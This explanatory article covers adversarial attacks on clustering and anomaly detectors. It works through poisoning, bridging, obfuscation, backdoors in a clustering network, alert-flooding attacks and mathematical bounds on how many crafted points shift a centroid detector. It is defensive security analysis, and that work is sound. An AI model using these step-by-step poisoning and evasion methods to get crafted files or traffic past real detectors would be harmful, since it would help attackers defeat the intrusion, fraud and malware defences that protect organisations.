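# Red teaming clustering and anomaly detection: how attacks on unsupervised learning differ from attacks on classifiers

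## Clustering, anomaly detection and the work of a red team

A supervised classifier learns from examples that each carry a correct label. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabeled data. Two of its standard tasks are clustering, which divides data points into groups of similar points, and anomaly detection, which builds a model of normal data and flags whatever departs from it.

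Security teams use clustering and anomaly detection largely because labels are scarce and a new kind of attack has no labelled examples. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) describes how clustering is used to group malware samples into families, pick out suspicious internet domains and generate antivirus signatures. Security teams also run anomaly detectors to catch network intrusions and payment fraud. Much of the data comes from sources that outsiders can add to. A honeypot, for example, is a machine that deliberately exposes known weaknesses so that malware will infect it, and anyone can add a file to its collection by attacking it.

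### Three ways to group seven files

Suppose an analyst describes each of seven suspicious files by a single number, such as its size, and the values are 1, 2, 3, 9, 10, 11 and 20. Real systems use many features per file, but the arithmetic works the same way. The descriptions of the three algorithms below follow *Clustering*, a chapter in the user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used open-source library.

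K-means needs the number of groups, k, in advance. It starts from k centres, often just k of the data points. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned points, and repeats until the centres hardly move. With k = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2, the first pass leaves the file at 1 alone and groups the other six, with a mean of about 9.2. On the second pass the files at 2 and 3 join the file at 1, and the algorithm settles on {1, 2, 3} and {9, 10, 11, 20}.

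K-means tries to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its centre, here 79, but it doesn't always find the minimum. Starting centres at 11 and 20 lead to {1, 2, 3, 9, 10, 11} and {20}, with a sum of 100, and no further pass improves on that, so practitioners run the algorithm several times from different starts. In the better solution, the file at 20 moves its group's centre from 10 to 12.5, where there is no file. Much of the attack literature relies on how easily means can be moved.

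Single-linkage clustering starts with each file in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, measuring the distance between groups as the distance between their closest members. The files at 1, 2 and 3 join at distance 1, and so do those at 9, 10 and 11. The two trios join at distance 6 (from 3 to 9), and the file at 20 joins last, at distance 9. These merges form a tree, or dendrogram, with single files as leaves and the whole collection as the root. The analyst gets clusters by cutting the tree at some height. A cut at 4 gives three groups, {1, 2, 3}, {9, 10, 11} and {20}, and a cut at 7 gives two. Because each merge depends only on the closest pair, the method can find clusters of odd shapes but handles noise poorly. Two extra files at 5 and 7 would leave no gap wider than 2 between the trios, so a cut at 4 would return them as one group. Placing points between clusters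 to merge them is known as bridging.

DBSCAN treats clusters as dense areas with sparse areas between them. It has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. With a radius of 1.5 and a minimum of two other files, the files at 2 and 10 are core points, because each has two others within reach. The files at 1, 3, 9 and 11 have only one neighbour each, but that neighbour is a core point, so they join its cluster as fringe members. The file at 20 is not within reach of any core point, so DBSCAN marks it as noise, which makes the algorithm a crude anomaly detector. The results depend heavily on the radius. At 0.5 every file is noise, and at 6 the two clusters merge.

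K-means produces a set of centres, so it can assign an eighth file to a cluster without starting over. Single-linkage and DBSCAN, in their standard forms, have no rule for assigning new files, so the analyst reruns them on all eight. Biggio and colleagues point out that clustering therefore has no separate test phase, so an adversary can influence the result only through the data that the algorithm groups.

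### From data to a score to an alert

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point in a region where normal data have low probability. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so a detector computes an anomaly score instead, which measures how far an input departs from what the detector learned as normal. The score need not be a probability. It is usually enough for it to rank inputs correctly from most to least normal, as *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) states explicitly. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector raises an alert when a score exceeds it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms.

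The simplest score is the distance from a centre. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) writes it as ‖x − c‖, where c is the mean of the training points, and the detector raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold θ. Trained on the files at 9, 10 and 11, the detector has its centre at 10, and a file at 20 scores 10. This score can fail when normal data form two clumps. Trained on both trios, the detector has its centre at 6, so a new file at 6 scores 0, the most normal score possible, although no normal file is near it. A kernel, which in effect measures distance in a transformed space, can fix this.

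Nearest-neighbour scores avoid the problem by measuring distance to the closest known points. The file at 6 is 3 away from its nearest neighbour, while the normal files are 1 away from theirs. The local outlier factor (LOF) refines this by dividing the average density around a point's neighbours by the density around the point itself. A normal point therefore scores about 1, even in a thinly populated region, while an isolated point scores well above 1.

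Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. Suppose a network monitor records two quantities that normally rise together, and that normal traffic sits at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). PCA keeps the diagonal and describes each observation by its position along it. The anomaly score is the residual, which is the squared distance from the observation to the diagonal. An observation at (3, 1) has a residual of 2, even though each value is normal on its own. An observation at (10, 10) is far from all the normal traffic but has a residual of 0, because the detector measures only distance from the diagonal.

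An autoencoder is a neural network that does something similar with curves instead of straight lines. Its encoder compresses an input into a few numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the input from them. Training minimises the difference between the original and the rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, which also serves as the anomaly score. Designers hope that a network trained on normal data will rebuild normal data well and everything else badly. According to Ruff and colleagues, autoencoders are among the most widely used deep learning methods for anomaly detection, and an autoencoder with only linear layers recovers the same subspace as PCA.

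The last family draws a boundary around the normal data directly. Support vector data description (SVDD) fits the smallest ball around the training points, with a penalty for any that fall outside. It minimises R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, where R is the radius, n is the number of training points and ξᵢ is how far point i falls outside. ν, which lies between 0 and 1, caps the share of training points left outside, so it roughly fixes the false alarm rate. The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) separates the data from the origin with a flat surface instead of a ball, but the two methods are equivalent with the most common kernel. Newer versions use a neural network to transform the data first.

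### Clean data, unchecked data and retraining

All of these detectors learn what is "normal" from a training set, so it matters a great deal whether anyone has checked that set. scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection* distinguishes novelty detection, which starts from clean training data, from outlier detection, which starts from data that already contain some anomalies. Certified clean data are rare. More often, the operator assumes that most of the data are normal and hopes the rest do little harm.

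If the centre-based detector is trained on the files at 9, 10 and 11, and its threshold is set at the highest score seen in training, the centre is 10, the threshold is 1, and a file at 20 triggers an alert. If one file at 20 gets into the training set, the centre moves to 12.5 and the threshold rises to 7.5. The detector then accepts everything from 5 to 20, including a second file at 20. Most of the damage comes from the higher threshold, a part of the system that research papers often skip. *DQS* (2025), a paper on anomaly detection in time series, notes that many supposedly unsupervised studies use labelled data to set their thresholds, and that anomalies in unlabelled training data push the threshold too high.

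A further problem with autoencoders is that they have enough capacity to memorise the anomalies in their training data. They then reconstruct real attacks accurately and score them as normal, as Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. Experiments on 57 datasets in *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) similarly indicate that unlabelled anomalies in the training set hurt every reconstruction-based detector, and every detector that learns its score by a related method, because training lowers the anomaly score of every training point, including attacks.

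A table in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) marks the neural one-class and reconstruction methods as needing clean data, and the older methods (nearest neighbours, LOF, PCA, the one-class SVM) as not needing it. The table reflects what the methods were designed for and doesn't guarantee that the older ones are safer. For example, scikit-learn describes the one-class SVM as sensitive to outliers unless the user tunes ν carefully.

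Cleaning the data first helps with ordinary contamination. Masakuna and colleagues track how each point's reconstruction changes during the early rounds of autoencoder training and delete the points whose history is unusual. Across 8 detectors and 10 datasets, this raised the F1 score by 11.2% on average, where F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks caught. But the method, like most outlier detectors, assumes that bad points are sparse, and an adversary who can add many similar points can violate that assumption.

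Some detectors train once and are exposed to attacks on their training data only then, but many need retraining. Network traffic, for example, changes with the time of day and the software in use, so operators retrain their detectors regularly, in the extreme case after every new observation. Kloft and Laskov give the update for a centre-based detector that stores a fixed number n of points as c′ = c + (x − x_old)/n, where the new point x replaces an old one. Nobody verifies x, so an outsider who can't alter the stored data can still move the centre a little with each new point the detector accepts. If the detector keeps every point, n grows and each new point has less effect, which makes the centre harder to push but also slower to adjust to legitimate changes in the data.

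### What a red team does

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* in its security glossary as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation, to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. For AI, NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines red teaming more loosely as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, to find flaws in a system. The stricter sense, attacking the system as a real adversary would but with permission, is more useful here. A red team must therefore decide which adversary to imitate, and in particular what that adversary wants and can reach.

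NIST sorts the main attacks on predictive systems into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data. Evasion and poisoning make the system misjudge its inputs. A spammer evades a trained spam filter by rewriting a message until it gets through. To poison the filter, the spammer tampers with its training data, for example by using a few hundred mail accounts to report spam as legitimate. Poisoning can also create a backdoor. The spammer gets messages with a rare phrase, the trigger, into the training set as legitimate mail. The filter then lets through any spam with that phrase but behaves normally on everything else. Among the attacks NIST catalogues, only backdoors require control over both the training data and the later inputs.

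An attacker who poisons a spam filter's training data must either corrupt the labels or find messages that do harm even when correctly labelled. Unsupervised learning removes this obstacle. A clustering algorithm uses only the position of each point, and an anomaly detector in effect treats every training point as normal, which is the label that most favours the attacker.

An adversary's choice of attack depends on what they can't change. Bhargava (2019), in *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, gives the example of a thief who wants to make one large purchase with a stolen credit card. Evasion would mean spending less, which defeats the purpose. With poisoning, the thief first feeds the detector harmless-looking transactions to change what it treats as normal, then makes the purchase as planned. Attackers with more freedom can use mimicry, a form of evasion in which the attack imitates recorded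 normal behaviour. A "red herring" attack sends junk to trigger so many false alarms that the operator switches the detector off.

### Measuring the damage

Testers would like to measure the harm an attack did by comparing the system's output with ground truth, meaning the correct answers. Ground truth is rarely available for deployed systems, but laboratory datasets include it. Most published results use one of four measures of harm.

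Suppose a detector gives four normal inputs the scores 1, 2, 3 and 5, and two attacks the scores 4 and 9. A threshold of 4.5 catches one attack and misses the other, so the false negative rate, the share of real attacks missed, is 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It measures how often a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. The attack at 9 scores higher than all four normal inputs and the attack at 4 scores higher than three, so the attack scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs. AUROC is therefore 7/8, or 0.875, where 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect.

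A paper that reports only AUROC may not reveal that an attack has made the detector fail completely. If an adversary disguises the stronger attack so that its score falls from 9 to 4.4, the detector misses every attack, a false negative rate of 100%, but AUROC falls only to 0.75. If the adversary instead poisons the training data so that the threshold rises to 10 and the ranking stays the same, the false negative rate is again 100% and AUROC does not change.

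For clustering, the measures compare two groupings of the same points. For example, with the file at 20 left out, the true families might be {1, 2, 3} and {9, 10, 11}, while a damaged system returns {1, 2}, {3, 9} and {10, 11}. The two groupings agree on 10 of the 15 possible pairs of files, with 2 pairs together in both and 8 apart in both, so the plain Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67. This overstates the system's accuracy, because random groupings with the same cluster sizes would agree on 56% of pairs on average. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts this chance level and rescales, so that 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no better than chance. Here the ARI is (10/15 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.24.

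Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much information one grouping gives about the other. The damaged grouping identifies the true family of any file in {1, 2} or {10, 11} but gives no information about the family of a file in {3, 9}. On average, it therefore provides two thirds of the one bit needed to name a file's family. Dividing this by the average information content of the two groupings (1 bit and 1.58 bits) gives an NMI of 0.52.

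NMI has no correction for chance and tends to rise with the number of clusters. If an attack split the collection into six groups of one file each, ARI would fall to 0, as it should, but NMI would rise to 0.56. Both measures give the same value whichever grouping comes first, and neither requires either grouping to be correct, so a tester without ground truth can use them to compare a system's output before and after an attack.

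## What an attacker aims at when there are no labels

The usual terms for attacks on machine learning depend on labels. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes integrity attacks, which let harmful inputs through, from availability attacks, which usually block legitimate ones. A spammer violates integrity by getting a message into the inbox, while a merchant violates availability by tricking a filter into blocking a rival shop's customers. Both definitions require a correct answer for every input, and the paper assumes that the learner has some way to get one.

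In a malware collection every file is malicious, and the analyst wants to know which files belong together. Biggio and colleagues therefore define violations by their effect on the grouping. An integrity violation moves chosen samples into a different group and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. An availability violation makes the whole grouping as bad as possible. A privacy violation extracts information about a system's users by reverse-engineering the clustering. For example, an outsider who adds an invented customer record and sees which group it joins learns something about the real customers in that group.

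Biggio and colleagues formalize attacks only on integrity and availability. They call the integrity attack obfuscation and the availability attack poisoning, although both work by tampering with the data.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

The framework describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Knowledge covers the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings. Capability covers how many samples the attacker can add and how far they can alter each one. Together these define an optimisation problem:

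maximise E_{θ∼μ}[g(A′; θ)] subject to A′ ∈ Ω(A)

A is the set of samples the attacker starts with, A′ is the set they submit, and Ω(A) contains every set they can submit. θ fully describes the system under attack. The attacker may be unsure of it, so μ gives each possible θ a probability. The function g measures how well the attack meets the goal, and E averages g over everything the attacker doesn't know.

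For poisoning, g is the distance between the groupings before and after the attack. The attacker may add at most m points, each within set limits, such as the range of the existing data. These points only need to disrupt the grouping, so the attacker can invent them from scratch. The distance covers only the original data. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) point out in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* that including the added points could distort the measured damage.

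In an obfuscation attack, the attacker starts with real malicious samples and a target grouping that puts them in a chosen cluster and leaves the original data in their existing clusters. The attacker then modifies the samples to minimise the distance between this target and the grouping the algorithm returns. Each sample may move by at most d_max, because malware that changes too much stops working.

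Solving either problem gives the attacker only a list of feature values, and they must still build a file that has them. Padding a file to a given size is easy, but producing a program with a specific pattern of behaviour may not be.

### A distance between two groupings

Suppose an analyst has four files with sizes 1, 2, 5 and 6. Single linkage with a cut at 2.5 groups them into {1, 2} and {5, 6}. An attacker then adds a file of size 3.5, which is 1.5 away from both 2 and 5, and the algorithm puts all five files in one group.

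To measure the change, Biggio and colleagues write a grouping as a matrix Y with a row for each file and a column for each cluster. An entry is 1 if the file belongs to that cluster and 0 otherwise. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so comparing Y with Y′ directly would register a difference whenever the algorithm merely renumbered its clusters. The product YYᵀ avoids this. It has a row and a column for each file, with a 1 wherever two files share a cluster. Leaving out the attacker's file, the matrices are:

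```
YYᵀ          Y′Y′ᵀ        size of difference
1 1 0 0      1 1 1 1      0 0 1 1
1 1 0 0      1 1 1 1      0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1      1 1 1 1      1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1      1 1 1 1      1 1 0 0
```

The distance is the Frobenius norm ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the difference. Here it is √8, or about 2.83. Biggio and colleagues describe it as a count of the pairs that are together in one grouping and apart in the other. Strictly, it is the square root of twice that count, since each of the four changed pairs appears twice in the matrix. Both versions rank attacks in the same order as the plain Rand index between the two groupings, which is 2/6 here, so the attacker's objective has no correction for chance either.

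A more serious limitation is that the distance measures change, not error. If all four files really came from one family, the attack has corrected the analyst's mistake but still scores 2.83. An attack that makes the algorithm return {1, 5} and {2, 6} also scores 2.83, although an analyst might notice one large cluster much sooner than two scrambled ones.

In the same example, an attacker who doesn't know where the operator will cut the tree can compensate by adding more samples. If the operator cuts at 1.2 instead of 2.5, the file at 3.5 ends up alone, the original groups survive and the distance is 0. An attacker who gives the 2.5 cut a probability of 0.7 and the 1.2 cut a probability of 0.3 can therefore expect a distance of 0.7 × 2.83, or 1.98. With two files, at 3 and 4, no gap is wider than 1, so everything merges under either cut and the expected distance is 2.83.

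In their experiments, Biggio and colleagues give the attacker perfect knowledge but let the algorithm choose the cut closest to the grouping before the attack. A real operator couldn't do that, because it requires knowing the clean result. Against the files at 3 and 4, the best cut would leave every file on its own, for a distance of 2. This rule favours the defender, so the experiments show the least damage a given set of added points would do. Even so, the bridging attack fragmented the groupings of real malware.

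Obfuscation uses the same distance. Suppose the attacker has a malicious file at 10 and wants it grouped with the files at 5 and 6. If they can change its size by 2, they move it to 8, which is within 2.5 of the file at 6, so it joins the cluster and the distance to the target clustering is 0. If they can change it only by 1, the file stays alone at 9. Two pairs are wrong, so the distance is 2.

### The same point against a classifier

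Suppose the analyst has labels and trains a classifier that gives each new file the label of its nearest known file. The files at 1 and 2 have label A, and those at 5 and 6 have label B, so the boundary lies at 3.5. An attacker adds a file at 3.5, and someone has to label it. If they label it A, the boundary moves to 4.25, and new files between 3.5 and 4.25 get the wrong label. The four original files keep their labels. In the clustering, an unlabeled file in the same place changed how the algorithm grouped each original file with two of the others.

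Attackers also have to search for a good point differently when the target is a clustering algorithm. Most classifiers have a loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse, and an attacker can follow its slope uphill. In the clustering example, adding one file anywhere between 2.5 and 4.5 merges the groups and adding one elsewhere does nothing, so the objective is either 2.83 or 0, with no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues note that no tractable formula predicts how a hierarchical clustering will respond to new points. K-means has a clear formula, but its result varies so much with the starting centres that prediction is almost as hard. The attacker has to use trial and error or rules of thumb that suit one algorithm.

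*Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* (2025) treats the attack as two nested optimisation problems. The clustering algorithm solves the inner one and the attacker solves the outer one. The case study is convex clustering, a method whose objective has a single minimum, so the starting point doesn't affect the result and the effects of small changes to the data are easier to analyse.

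An attacker's goal is simpler against an anomaly detector than against a clustering. The attacker wants a score at or below the threshold, and any change that lowers the score is progress. A centre-based detector accepts a file x if its distance from the centre c is at most the threshold θ, or ‖x − c‖ ≤ θ. With a centre at 10 and a threshold of 1, any file between 9 and 11 passes, and moving a file from 20 towards 11 brings it steadily closer to passing. The attacker can move x, which is evasion, or use poisoning to move c or raise θ. Kloft and Laskov define the goal of their poisoning attack as making the detector accept one particular point that it would currently reject.

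| | Classifier | Clustering | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants to change | The label of an input | Which points share a group | Which side of the threshold a score falls on |
| What guides the search | The loss | Often only trial and error | The anomaly score |
| What labels do to poisoning | Limit it, if someone checks them | Nothing | Nothing |
| How the attacker measures success | Wrong answers on labelled data | Distance from the old grouping or to a target | An attack without an alert, or an alert without an attack |

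### When a clustering meets new inputs

Biggio and colleagues claim that clustering has no test phase, except that someone might probe the algorithm just to learn about it. The claim holds for single linkage and DBSCAN in their standard forms, and it makes poisoning and evasion harder to distinguish. The file that moved from 10 to 8 was evading detection, as a spam message does, but it also became part of the data and could have served as a bridge for other files.

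The claim fails for k-means once an operator uses the stored centres to sort later files. With the centres at 2 and 12.5 from the earlier seven-file example, the boundary is at 7.25. Someone with a file at 9 can shrink it to 7, and the system will put it with the small files. This is ordinary evasion, since the training data and the centres stay the same.

Attackers can also target neural clustering models through the inputs they receive after training. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) studies a model with an encoder and a clustering head, which assigns the encoder's output to a cluster. Once trained, such a model can sort inputs it has never seen. The attacker has no labels and can't touch the code or the training settings, but can poison the unlabelled training set to plant a backdoor that later inputs trigger. Other researchers have fooled trained clustering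 networks with altered inputs alone.

A clustering step with no test phase may still be part of a system that has one. Biggio and colleagues base one experiment on a tool that clusters malware by its web traffic so that analysts can generate signatures for spotting infected machines. Only the signatures, not the single-linkage clustering itself, are applied to new traffic. If an attacker splits a malware family across clusters, the signatures may later miss that family's traffic. A red team that tests only the clustering would see that some files had been regrouped, but would not see the missed infections.

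### Easy to feed and easy to copy

Barreno and colleagues mention careful hand labelling as a case in which an attacker can't choose the label of a training example. NIST also lists limits on label control as part of an attacker's capability, but only for supervised learning. Someone who labels a file by hand has to look at it, and may throw it out. In an unlabelled pipeline nobody has a reason to look at each sample, and people often use such pipelines to avoid that work.

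Malware collections are especially open to attackers because anyone can submit files to public analysis services such as VirusTotal, where registered users collect malware for research. In a case recorded by AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee found variants of one ransomware program on VirusTotal, all with the same compile time. Someone had made them with *metame*, a tool that rewrites a program's code. Some of the variants would not run but were still classified as the same ransomware family. Broken, mass-produced files can therefore enter such a collection and receive a family name, though the record does not show that they harmed anyone's clustering.

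Whether data are labelled does not determine how well they are protected from tampering. A spam filter that learns from users' reports gets its labels from strangers, who could include attackers. For network detectors, Kloft and Laskov describe an attacker who can add new data but cannot change stored data.

Attackers can often copy the model as well. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence must stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A detector learns from normal traffic, and an attacker who can listen to the same application sees roughly the same traffic, so they can train a surrogate on it without any labelled attacks. To copy a classifier this way, they would also need the labels, or enough access to query the original. For malware clustering, an attacker can run a honeypot and collect files from the same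 sources as the defender.

How closely a surrogate matches the target model depends on the algorithm. The mean of a thousand requests is usually close to the mean of another thousand from the same source, so a surrogate for a centre-based detector should be accurate. Single linkage depends on the narrowest gap between clusters, which may be set by two files missing from the attacker's sample. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the trained model exactly at all times. That is a sensible worst case for a security analysis, but an attacker can't learn a threshold that an operator set by hand just by listening to traffic.

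### Flooding the operator with false alarms

An attacker can also leave the detector working and overwhelm the people who read its alerts. Suppose an analyst can check 40 alerts a day, and the detector raises 20 false alerts and 2 real ones, so the analyst checks them all. If an attacker sends junk that triggers another 400 alerts, and the analyst picks 40 of the 422 at random, each real alert has about a 9% chance of being checked. The detector still flags every attack, so its false negative rate is 0.

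The idea is older than most research on attacking machine learning. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, built a tool that could set off nearly all the alarms in Snort, an intrusion detector that compares traffic with a list of known attack patterns. The technique, which they called squealing, can hide a real attack among false alarms, put the blame on an innocent machine, or discredit the detector's logs as evidence. An attacker can also trigger the same alarm harmlessly until the administrator learns to ignore it, then launch a real attack that triggers that alarm. Patton and colleagues add that false data could distort an anomaly detector's model of normal traffic, but they tested only Snort.

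Another tool of the time, Stick, could send 450 fake attacks from random addresses within two seconds. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) recounts that the FBI warned about it in March 2001. The paper identifies the channel between detector and operator as the weak point, since every alert has to pass through it. It proposes limiting the rate of alerts and also linking related ones. A rate limit alone could discard the real alert along with the fake ones.

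Barreno and colleagues thought attacks of this type were uncommon against the learning part of a system, because someone who wants to cause disruption without touching the training data has easier options. That reasoning looks weak for anomaly detectors, since an attacker may be able to trigger one just by sending something strange, whereas triggering Snort requires matching its rules.

An experiment on Kitsune, a network detector built from autoencoders, supports this. In *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) pushed all 1,000 of their benign inputs over the alert threshold. Their best method changed an average of 1.21 of about 100 features. The same method changed an average of 8.74 features to get malicious inputs under the threshold, and two simpler methods almost never managed it. (The paper labels the first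 experiment an integrity attack, but by its own definitions false alarms violate availability.) Clements and colleagues suggest that the threshold lies much closer to the benign data, which is what an operator who wants to catch attacks would choose. They changed the features directly instead of building real packets, so the results don't show how hard either attack would be on a live network.

Recent threat models treat human attention as a resource an attacker can exhaust. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) lists it alongside memory and bandwidth, and adds that attackers may exploit harmless changes in behaviour to cause false alarms. *RADAMS* (2021) models an attack on an industrial plant in which repeated login attempts keep operators busy while a temperature sensor reports the real problem. *RedHerring Attack* (2025)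 describes an attack on trust, in which the attacker alters a text so that a detector of manipulated text flags it while the main classifier still classifies it correctly. Moderators who keep checking such flags and finding nothing wrong may stop trusting the detector.

How strongly operators react is less certain. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) reports that one intrusion detector flagged 28.6% of benign records with no attacker present. After its developers shrank the network by removing the same share of connections from each layer, it flagged 56.3% on average, though the rate varied greatly between training runs. The paper calls it a hypothesis that staff would respond by raising their thresholds or dismissing real attacks.

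Measures against false alarms can help an attacker who wants to suppress real ones. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026) tests hospital heart monitors that use two sensors, an electrocardiogram and an optical pulse sensor. The electrocardiogram alone raised an alarm in 15% of normal periods. Requiring both sensors to agree cut this to 3.7%, and an attacker who controlled only the pulse sensor could then create few false alarms. However, that attacker could now block real alarms by making the pulse look normal.

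## Mathematical limits on poisoning an anomaly detector

A failed attack in a test is weak evidence that a detector is secure, because a real attacker may try a better one. Kloft and Laskov argue that only a mathematical analysis of a specific attack on a specific algorithm can give a security guarantee. They provide such an analysis for the simplest detector, which scores each input by its distance from a running mean.

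In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to the design of virus and intrusion detectors. They credit the first analysis to Nelson (2005) and to Nelson and Joseph (2006), who studied a detector that never discards data. Kloft and Laskov extended the analysis to detectors that forget old data and to attackers who control only part of the traffic.

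### How far the centre has to move

The detector accepts an input if it lies within a threshold distance r of the centre c, a region called the normal ball. Accepted inputs join the training data and shift the centre, and the detector discards the rest. The attacker knows the model but can only add points, and wants the detector to accept a malicious input A that is initially outside the ball.

Take the detector trained on files of size 9, 10 and 11, with its centre at 10 and a radius of 1, and suppose the attacker's file has size 14. The detector will accept that file once the centre reaches 13, so the attacker must move the centre by three radii. Kloft and Laskov call this quantity the relative displacement:

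D = (cᵢ − c₀)·a / r

Here c₀ is the original centre, cᵢ is the centre after i attack points, and a is an arrow of length 1 pointing from c₀ towards A. The dot product measures only movement towards the target. If A starts at distance d from the centre, the attacker needs D = (d − r)/r, which is 3 in the example. Halving the radius would raise this to 7, but the detector would then reject the ordinary files at 9 and 11.

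The attacker's points must lie inside the ball, or the detector will discard them. An attack point has the form x = c + b, where b is at most r long. If adding x brings the detector's total to m points, the mean moves by b/m and D grows by (b·a)/(rm). This growth is largest when b has length r and points straight at the target A, which puts x on the edge of the ball and adds 1/m to D. A point on the edge but 60 degrees off that direction would add half as much.

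In the example, the attacker first sends a file of size 11. The centre moves to 10.25 and the edge moves to 11.25, so the attacker next sends a file of size 11.25. Each file looks normal when it arrives.

### When the detector keeps everything

Suppose the detector starts with n clean points and never discards any. The attack points add 1/(n+1), 1/(n+2) and so on to D, so after i of them:

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

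The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. Solving for i gives the minimum number of points the attacker needs, i ≥ n(e^D − 1). With n = 1,000 and D = 3, that is at least 19,086 points. Adding up the fractions exactly gives 19,096, so the bound is very close. The number of points grows exponentially with distance, and for D = 6 the attacker needs more than 400,000.

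Retraining in batches makes the attack even harder. If the detector updates its centre once a week, every point sent that week must lie within the old ball, so the centre moves by less than one radius no matter how many points arrive. Moving it three radii therefore takes at least four updates. With exactly four, the attacker needs the fewest points by moving the centre 0.75 radii each time, which quadruples the stored data each week and takes 255,000 points in total. With ten updates, the attacker needs about 34,400.

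Because a detector that keeps everything adapts so slowly to legitimate changes, Kloft and Laskov consider the exponential bound of little practical use.

### When the detector forgets

A detector with a fixed window holds n points and drops one whenever a new one arrives. Kloft and Laskov consider four rules for choosing which to drop. The easiest to analyse is average-out, which subtracts a copy of the current mean instead of a real point:

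c′ = c + (x − c)/n

The best attack point is still on the edge of the ball, but each one now adds 1/n to D because the window never grows. After i points, D = i/n, and the attacker needs only 3,000 points to move the centre by three radii. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average.

Dropping the oldest point helps the attacker more than dropping an average point, although Kloft and Laskov treat the two as essentially the same. As the attack proceeds, the oldest points lie behind the moving centre, so removing one pushes the mean further forward. If all new points come from the attacker, moving the centre by three radii takes only about 1,670 points.

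| What the detector drops | Attack points needed for D = 3, with n = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | At least 19,086 |
| A copy of the mean (average-out) | 3,000 |
| A random point | 3,000 on average |
| The oldest point | About 1,670 |
| The new point's nearest neighbour (nearest-out) | Depends on the number of dimensions |

An attacker can still move the centre under nearest-out, but a point at the edge has little effect because it replaces a stored point that is already near the edge. With files at 9, 10 and 11, a new file at 11 replaces the old one at 11 and the centre doesn't move. The attacker does better by sending a file just below 10.5, which replaces the file at 10. This raises the sum of the stored values by almost 0.5, compared with 1 under average-out.

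To find the best point in general, the attacker divides the ball into cells, one for each stored point, where a cell contains every location closer to that point than to any other. In each cell they find the location furthest towards the target, then send the one that gains the most over the stored point it would replace. Standard optimisation software can do this. The attacker must also watch for cells about to leave the moving ball, because the detector would then keep those points forever, which would slow the attack.

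Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack on 100 random points in 2 to 100 dimensions, sending 500 attack points each time. The centre moved at a steady rate, and the rate rose with the number of dimensions. In two dimensions nearest-out was about as secure as keeping all the data, but in high dimensions it was less secure than average-out.

Kloft and Laskov explain the trend with a rough argument about volume. If n equal cells fill a ball of radius R in d dimensions, each has a radius of about R/n^(1/d). With n = 100, that radius is 0.1R in two dimensions, 0.63R in ten and 0.95R in a hundred. In high dimensions every cell is nearly as wide as the ball, so the attacker can always find a long step. The argument does not explain why nearest-out did worse than average-out, since it predicts at most the same rate. They also prove that the attacker never needs to leave the space spanned by the stored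 points and the target direction, so the effect levels off once d exceeds n.

### When normal traffic pulls back

So far every new point has come from the attacker. A working detector also receives normal traffic, which pulls the centre back. Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and is otherwise a normal point, drawn from a distribution whose mean is the original centre. Under average-out, an attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n, and a normal point moves it back by D/n on average. The expected displacement therefore follows:

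E(Dᵢ₊₁) = E(Dᵢ) + [ν − (1 − ν)E(Dᵢ)]/n

The further the centre has moved, the harder normal traffic pulls. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, which gives the cap:

E(D) ≤ ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, however long they continue. With 20% the cap is 0.25 radii, and with 50% it is 1. To move the centre by D radii, an attacker needs a share of D/(1 + D), so moving it by three radii takes 75% of the traffic. A larger window slows the centre's approach to the cap but does not change the cap. With a window of n = 1,000 points and an attacker share of ν = 0.05, the expected displacement reaches 61% of the cap after 1,000 new points, of which about 50 are the attacker's.

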